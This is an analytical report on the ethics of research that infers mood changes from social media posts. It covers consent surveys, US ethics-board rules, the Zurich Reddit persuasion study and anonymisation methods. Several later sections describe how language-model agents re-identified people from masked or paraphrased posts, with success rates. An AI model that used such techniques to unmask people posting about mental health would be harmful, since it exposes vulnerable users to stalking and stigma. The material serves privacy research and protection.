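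Participants were more worried about systems that pick out individuals. They feared stigma and errors, and one woman with a history of depression said a message telling her she seemed low might make her feel even lower. Yet many liked the idea of a therapist following a patient's mood through social media between appointments, as long as the patient agreed. This is very close to the use the recent shared tasks are meant to support, so participants objected less to the inference itself than to making it without permission. The groups were small and mostly young men, many recruited through Reddit.

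Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed a larger group, 268 Twitter users, for *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018). Few had known that researchers could use their public tweets, and most thought researchers should need permission. Their answers depended on who was doing the research, what it was about and how the results would appear. Someone who hasn't heard of a practice can't have agreed to it by continuing to post, which is a problem for the idea of implied consent.

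In *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression*, Ford (2019) surveyed 183 people in the UK, though not all answered every question. The survey asked about a scenario in which software would analyse Facebook posts for signs of depression so that charities could show people adverts for their services.

| Question | Share who said yes |
|---|---|
| Do you support the idea? | 60.0% (96 of 160) |
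| Would you consent to the analysis of your own posts? | 43.9% (69 of 157) |
| Would you be comfortable with it without your explicit consent? | 15.3% (24 of 157) |

So a majority supported a system that most would not have joined, and very few were happy to be included without being asked. Participants tended to agree that the analysis could reach people who struggle to seek help, but also to find it intrusive. They were less comfortable with a human reading their posts for signs of depression than with an algorithm doing so. This is awkward for the field, because human annotators have to read the posts before a model can learn from them, and human review is one of the main protections against acting on a false alarm.

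Ford recruited partly through mental-health charities, and 62.3% of the participants had had depressive symptoms serious enough to make them think about seeking help. The sample is therefore a poor guide to the average Facebook user but a better one to the people such a system would try to find. The results may not apply to Reddit, because three-quarters of participants shared their state of mind on Facebook with friends only, while Reddit users mostly write for strangers under a false name.

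All three studies predate ChatGPT. Since then, many people have learned that companies train AI on what they post, which may have made some more protective of their posts and others more resigned. None of the three covered detecting when a person's mood changed. But all three found that people distinguish between statistics about a population and judgements about themselves, and that many who like a project's purpose still want to be asked first. These findings probably still hold.

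### Ways of asking, and what they cost

The CLPsych workshop has used data from people who agreed. Its 2021 shared task, on predicting suicide attempts, used tweets donated through OurDataHelps, a project that invites people to give researchers access to their social media accounts. Donors also answer questions about their mental health, including past suicide attempts, and families can donate the data of someone who has died. Researchers therefore learn what happened from the donor or the family and don't have to infer it from posts, as they do with the Reddit timelines.

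Data donation is slow and tends to produce small datasets, because donors have to hear about the project, trust it and feel well enough to take part. Relatives can say what they think the person would have wanted, but they may be wrong. A donor also can't consent for friends whose replies are in the same conversations, so researchers still have to decide whether to remove those replies.

Donating data also leaves open whether it can later be used for a new purpose. Under Aalto University's *Terms of Service for Data Donation Platform*, researchers may use donated data only for research, and each study has a privacy statement describing its purpose. If the Reddit users had donated their timelines in 2022 for a study of mood changes, the organisers would have had to consider whether the 2025 well-being scores and summaries still fell within that purpose.

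Dynamic consent, an approach from medical research, deals with this by asking participants again for each new use of their data. They have an online account where they can see each proposed use, accept or refuse it, and change their minds later. The forty people in the 2025 data would have received one request that year and another in 2026, and someone who had posted at 15 could have decided again as an adult. But the researchers would need to keep a way of contacting everyone, and that link between the data and the person could leak. Each request would also remind people of a bad time in their lives. The project would also have to decide how to treat people who don't reply. The dataset would shrink every year if they were counted as refusing, but counting them as agreeing would mean continuing to use the data of people who have lost interest or died.

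An opt-out keeps more people in a study and costs less. A platform such as TalkLife could add a switch to its settings, announce each project in the app and wait a month before sharing any posts. This would work well for active users who read announcements, but it wouldn't help people who had left the platform. The users with the least energy to deal with settings may also have the most sensitive posts. Researchers who copy public posts from Reddit have no comparable way to reach everyone. If they don't announce the project, an opt-out has the same flaw as Samaritans Radar's.

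Researchers can also consult a community before they collect any data. They could describe the study to a forum's moderators and members, show them an invented timeline with its labels, and ask what would worry them. Members might accept the study but ask the researchers to leave out posts from other forums, or to exclude anyone who had said they were under 18. Consultation takes less work than contacting thousands of people, and it can reveal problems the researchers hadn't thought of.

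Moderators can't consent for their members, and most people in a forum today did not post there in 2015. The loudest members may not speak for the rest. The 2022 organisers also drew on many forums, which might have given conflicting answers if asked. They could have left out the forums that objected, though the dataset would have been smaller and less varied. Researchers who aren't willing to leave out forums that object should tell members that they are announcing the study, not asking for permission.

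## What does an ethics board check, and what does it leave out?

When researchers don't ask people for permission, an ethics board is supposed to look after those people's interests. The TalkLife team had a board's approval before it started. In the United States, however, a team that wants to detect moments of change in public posts may not have to go before a board. If it does, under federal rules the board should disregard much of the risk that someone will misuse the finished detector.

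### A moments-of-change project under the Common Rule

The Common Rule is the main set of US regulations on research with people. It applies to federally funded research, and many universities apply it to all their research with people. Benton, Coppersmith and Dredze explain in *Ethical Research Protocols for Social Media Health Research* (2017) that a board has at least five members, one of them from outside the institution. Suppose an American team wants to copy old Reddit posts by Maya and a few hundred other people, label the changes of mood and train a model.

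The project has to count as research, meaning that it aims to produce generalizable knowledge. According to the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises the US health department, collecting data only to train a program still counts if the program is meant for use on new people. SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) compares such a tool to a new diagnostic test and recommends the same oversight for both.

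Maya also has to be a "human subject". The rule defines this as a living person whom researchers interact with to obtain information about them, or whose "identifiable private information" researchers obtain, use, study, analyse or generate. The rule therefore doesn't cover people who posted in the suicide-support forum and have since died. The team doesn't interact with Maya, so she is a subject only if her posts are both private and identifiable.

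Public posts usually fall outside the board's review at this step. Information is private, roughly, if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was recording it or that it would not become public, and a post in an open forum rarely meets that test. The TalkLife posts would probably fall outside review for a different reason, because the researchers received them without names and couldn't readily tell who wrote them.

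The word "generate", which the government added in 2018, makes this less clear-cut. Maya published her posts but not the date her mood collapsed, so a team that labels that date has arguably generated private information about her. SACHRP similarly worries that inference could let researchers create "virtual subjects" and study them without following the rules. But generated information counts only if it is identifiable, so a team that has deleted Maya's handle can argue that she isn't a subject.

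If a board decides that a person whose posts are studied is a human subject, the project will probably be exempt from full review. One exemption covers existing information that is publicly available, or that researchers record in a way that doesn't readily identify anyone. According to Benton and colleagues, a team that wants an exemption must still apply to the board for it, but a team whose work involves no human subjects needn't apply at all. In that case, perhaps nobody outside the team ever looks at the plan.

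SACHRP expects boards to treat the few remaining projects as minimal risk, review them by a faster procedure and waive consent on the grounds that the research would be impracticable without a waiver. Those grounds are weak for a dataset as small as the 2022 Reddit timelines. SACHRP concludes that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective", because the government wrote the exemptions before this kind of research was common.

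Specialists disagree on how to apply the definition of human subjects research. Benton and colleagues believe that observing people's social media activity is human subjects research and needs a board's review. When they submitted their paper, one anonymous reviewer wrote that online data might not qualify for an exemption if they included account handles. Another wrote that health research using only public posts wasn't human subjects research at all.

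Britain has no equivalent of the Common Rule for ordinary university research. Universities write their own policies, partly to satisfy funders, and a committee can generally review a project because its data are sensitive, without first deciding whether the people who wrote the posts are "human subjects". Tsakalidis and colleagues went through this kind of review at Warwick, while an American board might have told them they didn't need to apply. They report only that the Warwick board approved the study, not what it asked or whether it made them change anything, so readers can't judge how much protection the approval added.

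### The clause on long-range effects

A US ethics board must decide whether a project's risks are reasonable in relation to its benefits. Under section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule, it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. Section 46.111, which sets the approval criteria, was still in place in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Basic HHS Policy for Protection of Human Research Subjects*.

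An insurer that ran a finished detector on its applicants would be applying knowledge gained in the research, so a board would have little authority to count the harm. But the wording excludes only "long-range" effects, so a board might still be able to count a more immediate harm. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) distinguishes harms by "causal proximity", or how directly they follow from the research. One of its examples is a study of a cluster of teenage suicides. If the published results identify a family and add to the stigma they face, the harm is direct and the board should consider it. If an insurer later refuses the family life insurance, SACHRP regards that harm as remote, even if the board could have foreseen it.

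By the same test, a board could object to a paper that quotes Maya's seventh post word for word, because a reader could search for the quote and find her account, but not to the risk that a gambling company might use the method on somebody else. Releasing a trained model is harder to classify. The researchers release it themselves, and SACHRP counts harm from the way they share their results as direct. But the model hurts nobody until another person downloads it and runs it on someone's posts, and SACHRP treats a harm that depends on a chain of events as remote. Most boards would probably take the second view. SACHRP expects most of them to read the clause as ruling out protection against group harms from profiling.

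Others read the clause similarly. *AI and the “downstream” risks of research*, from PRIM&R, a US association for people who oversee research ethics, discusses the clause alongside a 2017 study that claimed to recognise sexual orientation from faces. The researchers had trained their algorithm on social media photos of openly gay people, and critics feared that repressive governments would use it on people who were not openly gay. A mood detector raises the same problem, since most of the people it could harm would never have been in the dataset.

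SACHRP also criticises the rule as lopsided, because boards may count benefits to society but not the corresponding harms. A team can tell the board that its detector may one day prevent suicides, but the board isn't supposed to consider that the detector may also one day help a stalker. However, the University of Nevada, Reno's *370. Assessing Reasonableness of Risks in Relation to Benefits* tells its board to disregard long-range benefits too.

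There are good reasons for such a clause. Research on policing or immigration can lead to policies that a board member dislikes, and a board that could reject a study for that reason would become a political censor. Boards also aren't especially good at predicting the future. But these reasons apply better to public policy than to a detector, whose likely misuses are fairly easy to list before anyone builds it.

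### What researchers report doing

*A Taxonomy of Ethical Tensions in Inferring Mental Health States* (Chancellor, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) identifies three areas of tension in this field: the gap between ethics committees and social media research, the validity of the data and predictions, and the implications of the research for the people it affects. A board's approval may resolve little in any of these areas. The board may never see the project, its members may not know enough about machine learning to question a model's accuracy, and the rules keep them from considering most of what happens after publication.

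Benton and colleagues propose protocols to fill some of the gaps. They recommend getting consent where possible. Where it isn't, a team can post a public statement describing what it collects and how it protects the data, and let people opt out by sending their account handle. They treat a mental-health label as sensitive even if it comes from a public post, and suggest storing labels separately from the posts, linked only by an anonymous ID. They also warn that a study of public data may need full review if the team later contacts users.

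These protocols mainly protect the people in the dataset. Benton and colleagues also ask researchers to consider from the start what harm an application might cause and whether a safer method would do the same good. But they leave the answer to the research team, which has an interest in going ahead.

Few early studies had ethics approval. Of the 48 reviewed in *Researching Mental Health Disorders in the Era of Social Media* (Wongkoblap, Vadillo and Curcin, 2017), nine had approval and two more used a dataset that did, according to *Toward an Ethical Framework for the Text Mining of Social Media* (Ford, Shepherd and colleagues, 2021). The 2021 paper found no obvious difference in method between the studies that sought approval and those that didn't.

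*A Systematic Review of Ethics Disclosures in Predictive Mental Health Research* (Ajmani, Chancellor and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence. It covers 129 papers published from 2013 to 2022 that used social media data to predict mental illness, and records which of 13 practices each paper mentioned.

| Practice | Share of papers that mention it |
|---|---|
| Who was included in or excluded from the data | 96.1% |
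| Changing personal details in quotes or examples | 81.4% |
| Whether the data source was public or private | 70.5% |
| Any interaction with the account holders | 53.5% |
| Possible harms | 50.4% |
| A separate section on ethics | 47.3% |
| An ethics board | 38.8% |
| De-identifying the data | 33.3% |
| Rules for sharing data or models | 33.3% |
| Consent, or why the team didn't seek it | 24.0% |
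| Payment of participants | 9.3% |
| How the team stored the data | 9.3% |
| Plans to tell participants or communities about the research | 7.8% |

A passing mention was enough for a paper to be counted, so the figures don't measure quality. The 38.8% for ethics boards includes papers that only explained why the team hadn't applied to one. Some teams may also have stored their data securely or consulted a board without mentioning it. Ajmani and colleagues think such omissions are more likely for data handling than for matters such as consent.

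Papers most often mention the practices that other researchers need to know about to repeat the experiment. They don't need to know whether Maya heard about the results to reproduce an accuracy score. Some poor arguments have also spread from paper to paper. Several teams between 2015 and 2022 wrote that asking for consent could be coercive, although consent is usually meant to prevent coercion. Ajmani and colleagues found no further justification for the claim.

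Disclosure is improving slowly. The average paper mentioned 5.33 of the 13 practices in 2013 and 6.83 in 2021 and 2022. Ajmani and colleagues project that the average will reach three-quarters of the practices by 2031. That may be optimistic, since the average rose by only about one practice every six years between those dates, and at that rate it wouldn't reach three-quarters until around 2040.

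### The case for going ahead without formal approval

Ford and colleagues reviewed 47 papers and reports and concluded that text mining of social media can often "legally and reasonably proceed without formal ethics approvals". On this view, people who write public posts are authors, and analysing their posts is more like studying published documents than experimenting on patients. Some researchers compare the analysis to watching people in a park. Review also takes time, and boards often feel ill-equipped to judge new methods, so applying for approval may delay useful work without making it safer.

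This position is reasonable for, say, counting mentions of a drug's side effects, but harder to defend for detecting moments of change. The comparison with a park works for reading a single post, but not for the equivalent of following one visitor for two months and writing down each time she cried. Ford and colleagues also attach conditions: researchers should keep people anonymous, look for possible harms with the help of the groups concerned, and seek approval before linking data from different sources. The experts they reviewed generally made an exception to the view that public data need no consent for sensitive topics or vulnerable people, and that exception covers nearly everyone in these datasets.

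### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Ethics review doesn't guarantee much either, as a University of Zurich study shows. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers tested whether AI-written comments could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members invite others to argue with them.

A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the project in 2024. The university later said the committee had considered the study exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding. According to the forum's moderators, the plan the committee saw involved arguments based on general values, and the researchers switched to personalised arguments without asking for a new review.

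The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI-generated comments, but the researchers posted more than a thousand without telling anyone there. Some were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For the personalised comments, the researchers used another model to guess the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history.

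The team told the moderators only afterwards. The moderators informed the members in April 2025 and complained to the university. The committee gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but the university at first judged the risks minimal and saw no grounds for stopping publication. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university said its committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

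Most of the anger at the Zurich study was about its deception, which a study of archived posts doesn't involve. But the researchers also guessed users' traits from their posting history, which is very close to what a moment-of-change model does. An American board would have had to treat the users as human subjects because the researchers interacted with them. If the researchers had only guessed traits, without any interaction, the project might not have needed review at all.

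The committee seems to have noticed the main problems in advance. It either couldn't insist on changes or chose not to, and evidently nobody checked what the researchers did next. Sending more projects to review would achieve little if committees only give advice and don't check whether researchers follow it.

### Proposed repairs

The federal clause doesn't bind conferences, so they could consider the risks that boards disregard. Ajmani and colleagues suggest giving authors extra space to discuss ethics and letting reviewers demand more detail. Some conferences already require an ethics statement, but the results are uneven. One paper in Ajmani and colleagues' sample stated that its public data and methods "do not involve any ethical or moral issues". A leading conference accepted the TalkLife paper, which had only one sentence on the risks of its application.

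A bigger weakness is that reviewers see a paper only after annotators have read the posts and researchers have built the model. Reviewers can still ask the authors not to release something, but it's too late to suggest a different study.

Tying an impact statement to funding avoids this problem. One example is a Stanford scheme that SACHRP lists among its suggested resources, without endorsing it. Applicants to one of the university's AI grant programmes had to describe the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them, and couldn't receive the money until they discussed the statement with a panel. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who ran the scheme, reported in 2021 that it had handled 41 proposals in its first year. Of the researchers they surveyed, 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project. That is encouraging, although researchers may be inclined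 to speak well of a process that controls their funding. The scheme also doesn't cover work that needs no grant, such as a student project using posts someone else has already collected.

People who have been depressed or suicidal could help reviewers recognise risks. The Scholarly Kitchen (2023) describes Data Hazards, a set of warning labels that researchers can apply to their own projects, and recommends talking to people with a range of experience because some risks aren't obvious to those who will never suffer from them. Such conversations might have helped Samaritans before it launched Radar.

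The University of Bristol's *The Data Hazards of mental health prediction* applies the labels to mental-health prediction. It warns that others could use the researchers' models on people outside the study who never consented. The researchers chose to predict a score on a scale instead of a diagnosis, to reduce the problems of putting people into categories. A score is less crude, but someone could still choose a cut-off and use it to make a list of unhappy people.

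People with lived experience would have more influence on a funding panel, or in a research team that is still deciding what to build, than on a US ethics board. A board member who had once been stalked might point out what an abusive ex-partner could do with a detector, and the chair could reply that the board isn't supposed to consider that risk. Nobody can speak for everyone who has been suicidal, so a panel would need several members with lived experience, and it should pay them.

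The US government could also rewrite the clause so that boards may consider specific, foreseeable misuse but still ignore effects on public policy. This would change little for public posts unless boards also interpreted "human subject" more broadly, because most projects using such posts are excluded from review before a board weighs any risks. The University of Washington has adopted a broader interpretation for some AI research on de-identified data, which now needs review because someone might re-identify the people in the data. So far its guidance covers only studies led by investigators at its medical school, but much of the work on moments of change comes from computer scientists.

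## Can a person's timeline be made anonymous?

Deleting the user names may be enough to keep a project out of a US ethics board's review, but it doesn't make the posts anonymous. Other people may know more about Maya than the researchers do, or may try harder to find her. (The law has its own definition of anonymous data.)

To identify the person behind a timeline, an outsider has to work out which account the posts came from and then who owns it. Reagle (2022), in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, points out that people whose accounts are found can feel exposed, suffer harassment or have to abandon a long-held pseudonym, even if nobody learns their real name.

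### Replacing user names with codes

The simplest step is to replace each username with a code, so that "maya_plants" becomes user 0417. This removes the username and any clue it contains, such as a year of birth. But a timeline needs the same code on all of a person's posts, so everything they wrote stays linked.

In 2006 the internet company AOL released its customers' search histories with codes in place of user names, and the New York Times identified one of the customers. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (*From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, 2026) gave the same data to an AI agent that could search the web. They removed histories in which people had searched for their own names and picked 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. In 10 of the 40, the agent named a specific person and the researchers found public evidence consistent with that identification.

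The researchers chose unusually revealing histories, so this rate doesn't apply to AOL customers in general. They also had no list of correct answers, so some of the ten could be wrong. Still, the agent had only searches to work from, and people write much more about themselves in posts.

### Masking names and places

Researchers can also use software to find and remove names and places in the text. Dorn, Nobles and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Feasibility of Off-the-Shelf Algorithms for Masking Directly Identifiable Information*, combined two freely available name-recognition programs with some simple rules and tested the result on 709 tweets. The tool found every web address and phone number and 99% of user names. It did much worse on people's names, missing about a quarter of them (recall 0.735), and about six in seven of the words it took for a person's name were something else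 (precision 0.144).

Across all types of information, the tool produced 298 false alarms and 23 misses, and 16 of the misses involved unusual capitals or punctuation. The lowercase name in a post like "sam's moved out" is an example of this style. The false alarms matter too, because they remove harmless words that a model might need. Dorn and colleagues concluded that off-the-shelf tools did not yet perform reasonably well.

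Those results are six years old, and a current language model would probably find many of the names the tool missed. But even perfect masking would leave many clues to a person's identity. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews about people's work, each using public facts about a real person who had revealed their identity on Reddit. They removed the direct identifiers and asked language models, most of which could search the web, to name the person.

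One comparison of safeguards used 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the interviewee. The models named the right person 75.1% of the time on average. After a standard masking program removed the remaining names of people, places and organisations, the average fell to 62.0%, and at least one model still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews. The program changed only 0.42% of the characters, because most of the clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a span of years.

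These percentages would be far too high for the average Reddit user, because everyone in the test had a public presence online and the 143 interviews were ones in which a model could identify the interviewee. Across all 822 interviews, the best models identified just under half of the interviewees. Comparing the results for masked and unmasked text is more useful than either figure alone, and it suggests that masking names helps only a little.

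In Maya's third post, masking would remove the name "Sam" but leave the mentions of four years and the car park. A stranger could do little with those details, but Sam would recognise the post at once, and so would any friend who had heard the story. To prevent that, the researchers would have to cut the sentence that makes the post a switch.

### Shifting the dates

Dates can help identify the person behind a timeline, because someone who knows when that person moved out after a break-up can look for posts about it on that day. Researchers can shift all of a person's dates by the same random number of days. This hides the real dates but preserves the order of the posts and the gaps between them, which a model needs to detect a gradual change.

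The gaps between posts form a pattern that can help identify a person. Maya posts on days 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10. If the first and last days are fixed, there are only 28 ways to post on eight days out of ten, so many other people would share her pattern. If the data also include the hour of each post, there are 28 × 24⁸ possible patterns, or about three trillion. Most of those are unlikely, since people sleep and have routines, but a timeline of 35 posts with exact times would almost certainly be unique.

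Giving each post its own random shift would break the pattern, but it could also destroy what the researchers want to study. With shifts of up to three days in either direction, Maya's lowest point could appear to come before the break-up.

Blurring dates may also protect people less than it seems to. Ko and colleagues gave an agent a few of one person's Netflix film ratings, with each date off by up to 21 days and about half of the scores off by a star, and asked it to find that person among 1,000 customers. Their best agent succeeded 79% of the time with two films and 95% with four. The pool was small and always included the right person, but two films with blurred dates provide very little information.

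### Disguising quotations

A published paper can expose the people it quotes even if nobody sees the dataset, because readers can search for the quotes online. Reagle tested this on 22 research reports that used Reddit posts. Three of the reports quoted posts word for word, and 19 claimed to have reworded them. Searching by hand, Reagle found original posts from all three of the verbatim reports and from 11 of the other 19. Some users had since deleted their posts from Reddit, but outside archives still had copies.

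Many of the disguises were weak. One report had added a single adjective to a twenty-word phrase, and another had changed only the punctuation. A third had reworded its quotes enough to defeat a direct search but gave the exact titles of the discussions they came from. The disguises that worked usually involved heavier rewriting or drew on a dozen or more forums, which gave a searcher far more posts to look through. Some researchers had also searched for their own disguised quotes before publishing, but this helped only if the search was thorough. One author had checked in a general search engine, and Reagle still found 12 of 17 posts by searching more narrowly.

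Several of the failures were accidents. Some authors had meant to reword every quote but lost track as they swapped quotes in and out during revisions. Reagle suggests a shared spreadsheet that lists each quote, its source and its disguise.

Most researchers who quote posts don't try to disguise them. In a review of 727 Reddit studies that Reagle cites, 28.5% used exact quotes and 2.5% said they had paraphrased. Reagle knew of nobody who had come to harm because of a quote in a research report, though someone whose ex-partner found them through a quote might never learn how.

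The TalkLife paper used both paraphrases and invented examples. Invented examples are safer, but readers can't check whether they are typical. One researcher told Reagle that an audience of sociologists had been upset to learn that the quotes on the slides were fabricated.

Reagle did these searches before language models could easily compare the meaning of two texts, so a paraphrase that couldn't be traced then might be traceable today. When Wen and Li paraphrased their masked interviews, the models' average success at identifying the person fell from 62.0% to 45.9%. Replacing true details with plausible false ones brought it down to 34.2%. Even then, some models labelled the contradictions as transcription errors and identified the right person.

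False details would cause problems in a timeline. If the researchers changed "Sam's moved out" to "Sam's lost his job", the post's label might no longer fit. A false detail could also point to another real person, who might have to explain posts about suicide that they never wrote.

### Why a timeline gives away more than a single post

Each post in a timeline can reveal another fact about its author, and together these facts narrow down who the author could be. Suppose that over several months Maya mentions in four posts that she is in her early thirties, works as a nurse, cycles to work and doesn't eat meat, none of which is secret. The table shows how many people in a city of a million would fit, using invented but plausible shares of the population.

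| Detail | Assumed share of people | People who still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the city | everyone | 1,000,000 |
| Woman in her early thirties | 1 in 25 | 40,000 |
| Nurse | 1 in 50 | 800 |
| Cycles to work | 1 in 20 | 40 |
| Vegetarian | 1 in 8 | 5 |

The calculation multiplies the shares:

1,000,000 × 1/25 × 1/50 × 1/20 × 1/8 = 5

This estimate assumes that the details are independent, so that a woman in her early thirties is no more likely than anyone else to be a nurse. But most nurses are women. If nine in ten are, about 1 in 28 women is a nurse, and nine people fit the description instead of five. Other connections between the details could raise or lower the number, but it would probably stay small.

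A moment of change adds a dated event to the details that could identify Maya. If 1 person in 400 has a live-in partner move out in a given month, the expected number of other people in the city who fit all five details is far below one, so Maya is almost certainly the only match.

Even if only one person fits a description, a reader may not know who she is. No public register lists vegetarian nurses who cycle, so a stranger would have to combine other sources to identify Maya, while one of her colleagues could do it from memory.

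K-anonymity, a traditional safeguard for tables of data, makes entries less precise until each record looks the same as at least k − 1 others. For example, researchers can replace an exact age with a range. It is hard to see how they could do the same for a timeline, because no two people write the same series of posts.

### How well language models find people

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models can identify a stranger from their posts. To be able to check the results, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles on their account pages. The researchers removed the direct identifiers and gave an AI agent with web access a summary of each person's posts. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people (67%). It named the wrong person 25 times, a precision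 of 90%, and in nearly all the other cases it named nobody. Running the agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile.

In a second experiment, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A stalker who knows someone's name and wants to find their anonymous account has the same task. A series of language models linked 45.1% of the profiles to the right account at 99% precision, compared with 0.1% for an older method without language models.

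The results were much weaker for film fans on Reddit. Lermen and colleagues studied 9,781 people who had posted in both the site's largest film forum and at least one of five smaller ones, and treated the two sets of posts as if they came from different accounts. At 99% precision, the models matched the two sets for only 2.8% of these people.

The Hacker News users were easier to find because they had linked their accounts publicly, so they probably hadn't been trying to hide, and because they often wrote about their careers, which LinkedIn profiles also describe. The film profiles contained only film reviews, and nearly half of these people had discussed just one film in both places. People with more films in common were easier to match. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people with one film in common and 48.1% for people with ten or more.

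Posts in mental-health forums fall somewhere between these cases. Many people use a separate account for them and avoid mentioning where they work. LinkedIn profiles also rarely mention a breakdown, so there is less to match between the two. Someone who posts once from a new account and never uses it again is probably quite hard to identify.

For their newly collected Reddit data, the 2022 organisers chose regular posters, and part of every timeline came from forums on subjects other than mental health, where people talk about their work, town and hobbies. The criteria that made the timelines good for studying mood also selected people who had revealed more about themselves.

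Another experiment by Lermen and colleagues is a closer comparison. They split Reddit users' comment histories into two parts, separated by a one-year gap, and tried to match the parts among 10,000 candidates. The models matched a third of the users at 99% precision. These users hadn't linked their accounts to anything, but two halves of one account are probably more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate. The histories also contained hundreds of comments, more than most timelines do.

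Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may overestimate how many people a real attacker would identify. They expect the share of wrong answers in their tests to be closer to what a real attacker would get, because a cautious system can give no answer when the evidence is weak. If so, an attacker with a mental-health dataset might identify only a small share of the people in it but could be fairly sure that those identifications were correct.

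The risk of identification also grows after the data have been shared, as models improve. On Wen and Li's 143 unmasked interviews, a small model from April 2025 identified 42% of the people, and a stronger model from July 2026 identified 95%. Researchers can't improve the masking in copies that other teams already hold. Cutting off a model's web access reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Using what they had learned in training, three models that anyone can download identified between 15% and 28% of the people in the full set of 822 interviews.

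### When the original posts are still public

Someone may not need to piece clues together to identify a Reddit timeline. The dataset contains text copied from a public website, where it is or was posted, so they could compare the two.

The field's own data show that such copies are recognisable. One timeline appeared in both Tsakalidis and colleagues' collection and the University of Maryland's, which Tsakalidis and colleagues took as a sign that the two collection methods were consistent. The overlap also means that anyone holding both collections could have matched the two copies. An outsider with a copy of Reddit's public posts could in principle match any timeline whose text and times are unchanged to its public copy, which includes the user name.

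The Maryland dataset covers 11,129 people who had posted in a suicide-support forum and an equal number who hadn't. According to the University of Maryland, the record of each post includes a coded user ID, the time, the forum, and the title and text after automatic de-identification. Masking names in the text does little to stop someone from matching a record to the original post, because the time, the forum and most of the words stay the same. The university warns that such data need particular care even after de-identification.

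TalkLife supplied the posts, so an outsider would first need a copy of the platform's posts. Other users can see much of this material, but collecting millions of posts is a bigger task than searching for one.

### Rewriting every post

If the original wording identifies people, researchers can share a rewritten version of the whole timeline. In *Evaluating Synthetic Data Generation from User Generated Text*, Chim, Ive and Liakata (2025) rewrote each post in the 500 TalkLife timelines in several ways. They then tested whether a simple program could trace each rewritten timeline back to its author among 37,900 users, given everything those users had posted. They also tested how well a model trained on the rewritten posts could find moments of change in real ones.

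The table gives some of the results. Recall here measures how well the model's flags cover the labelled stretches of change, so the figures differ from the post-by-post scores for the same data.

| Version of the timelines | Users traced | Recall, escalations | Recall, switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 100% | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Edited towards an average style | 99% | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Translated into German and back | 97% | 0.33 | 0.15 |
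| Sentence structure changed consistently | 32% | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrased by a language model | 5% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Rewritten with differential privacy | 0% | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The style edits came from a method designed to disguise authors, but they protected almost nobody. Paraphrasing with a language model worked far better and kept most of the escalations, but recall for switches fell by half. This may be partly because paraphrasing can change the mood of a post. In one paraphrase of a flat remark from Twitter, the writer was "absolutely tickled pink". Many changes like that would make a dataset about mood unreliable.

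There are reasons for some caution about the 5% figure. The tracing program had more data than most attackers would, since it could search every user's full history. But it only compared short runs of letters, so it would miss a paraphrase that kept all the facts and changed all the words. A language model could look for the facts, and Wen and Li's results suggest it would often succeed. The test also left out dates. Chim and colleagues regard preventing re-identification in a series of posts as an open problem.

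A more selective approach removes only the phrases that identify someone. Wen and Li recorded how models had identified people and trained a small model to find the passages that made this possible. Removing those passages cut the average rate of successful identification to 35.1%, about as low as false details did, and changed 2.64% of the characters. Wen and Li haven't tested this on timelines, where the most revealing passage may also be the one that explains the change of mood.

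### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these methods that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise so that the output depends only to a limited degree on any one input. In the version that Chim and colleagues used, a program converts a post into numbers, adds noise to them and writes a new post from the result. For any two possible originals x and x′, and any set S of rewritten posts,

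P(output in S, given x) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S, given x′) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.1, so the rewritten post reveals almost nothing about which original it came from.

Chim and colleagues set ε to 50 for the timelines. At that value e^ε is about 5 × 10²¹, so the formula guarantees almost no privacy. They also treated each post separately, and they acknowledge that this adds less noise than a formal guarantee would need for a person with many posts. The simplest way to account for this is to add up the ε values of the posts, which gives a timeline of 35 posts an ε of 1,750.

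Yet the program traced none of the users. The formula describes the worst case, and in practice the noise removed nearly all of the posts' original content. At the same setting, the method turned a short tweet into a passage that began "This article is over 2 years old". Models trained on such text found hardly any moments of change, and a meaningful privacy guarantee would need still more noise.

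Better methods may narrow the gap, but part of the difficulty is inherent in the task. Differential privacy adds noise to hide each person's contribution to the data. This works well for statistics about large groups, such as the average mood of all users on Sundays, because hiding one person barely changes the average. But a moment of change is a fact about one person, which is what the noise is meant to hide.

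### Inventing new timelines

Researchers can also train a generator on real timelines and have it invent new ones, so that no invented person corresponds to a real one. *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models* (2025) warns that a generator may reveal parts of its training data if the dataset is too small, as most mental-health datasets are. Very general output reveals less but is also less useful. With timelines from 40 people, as in the last two shared tasks, a generator could easily memorize someone's story instead of learning how moods change.

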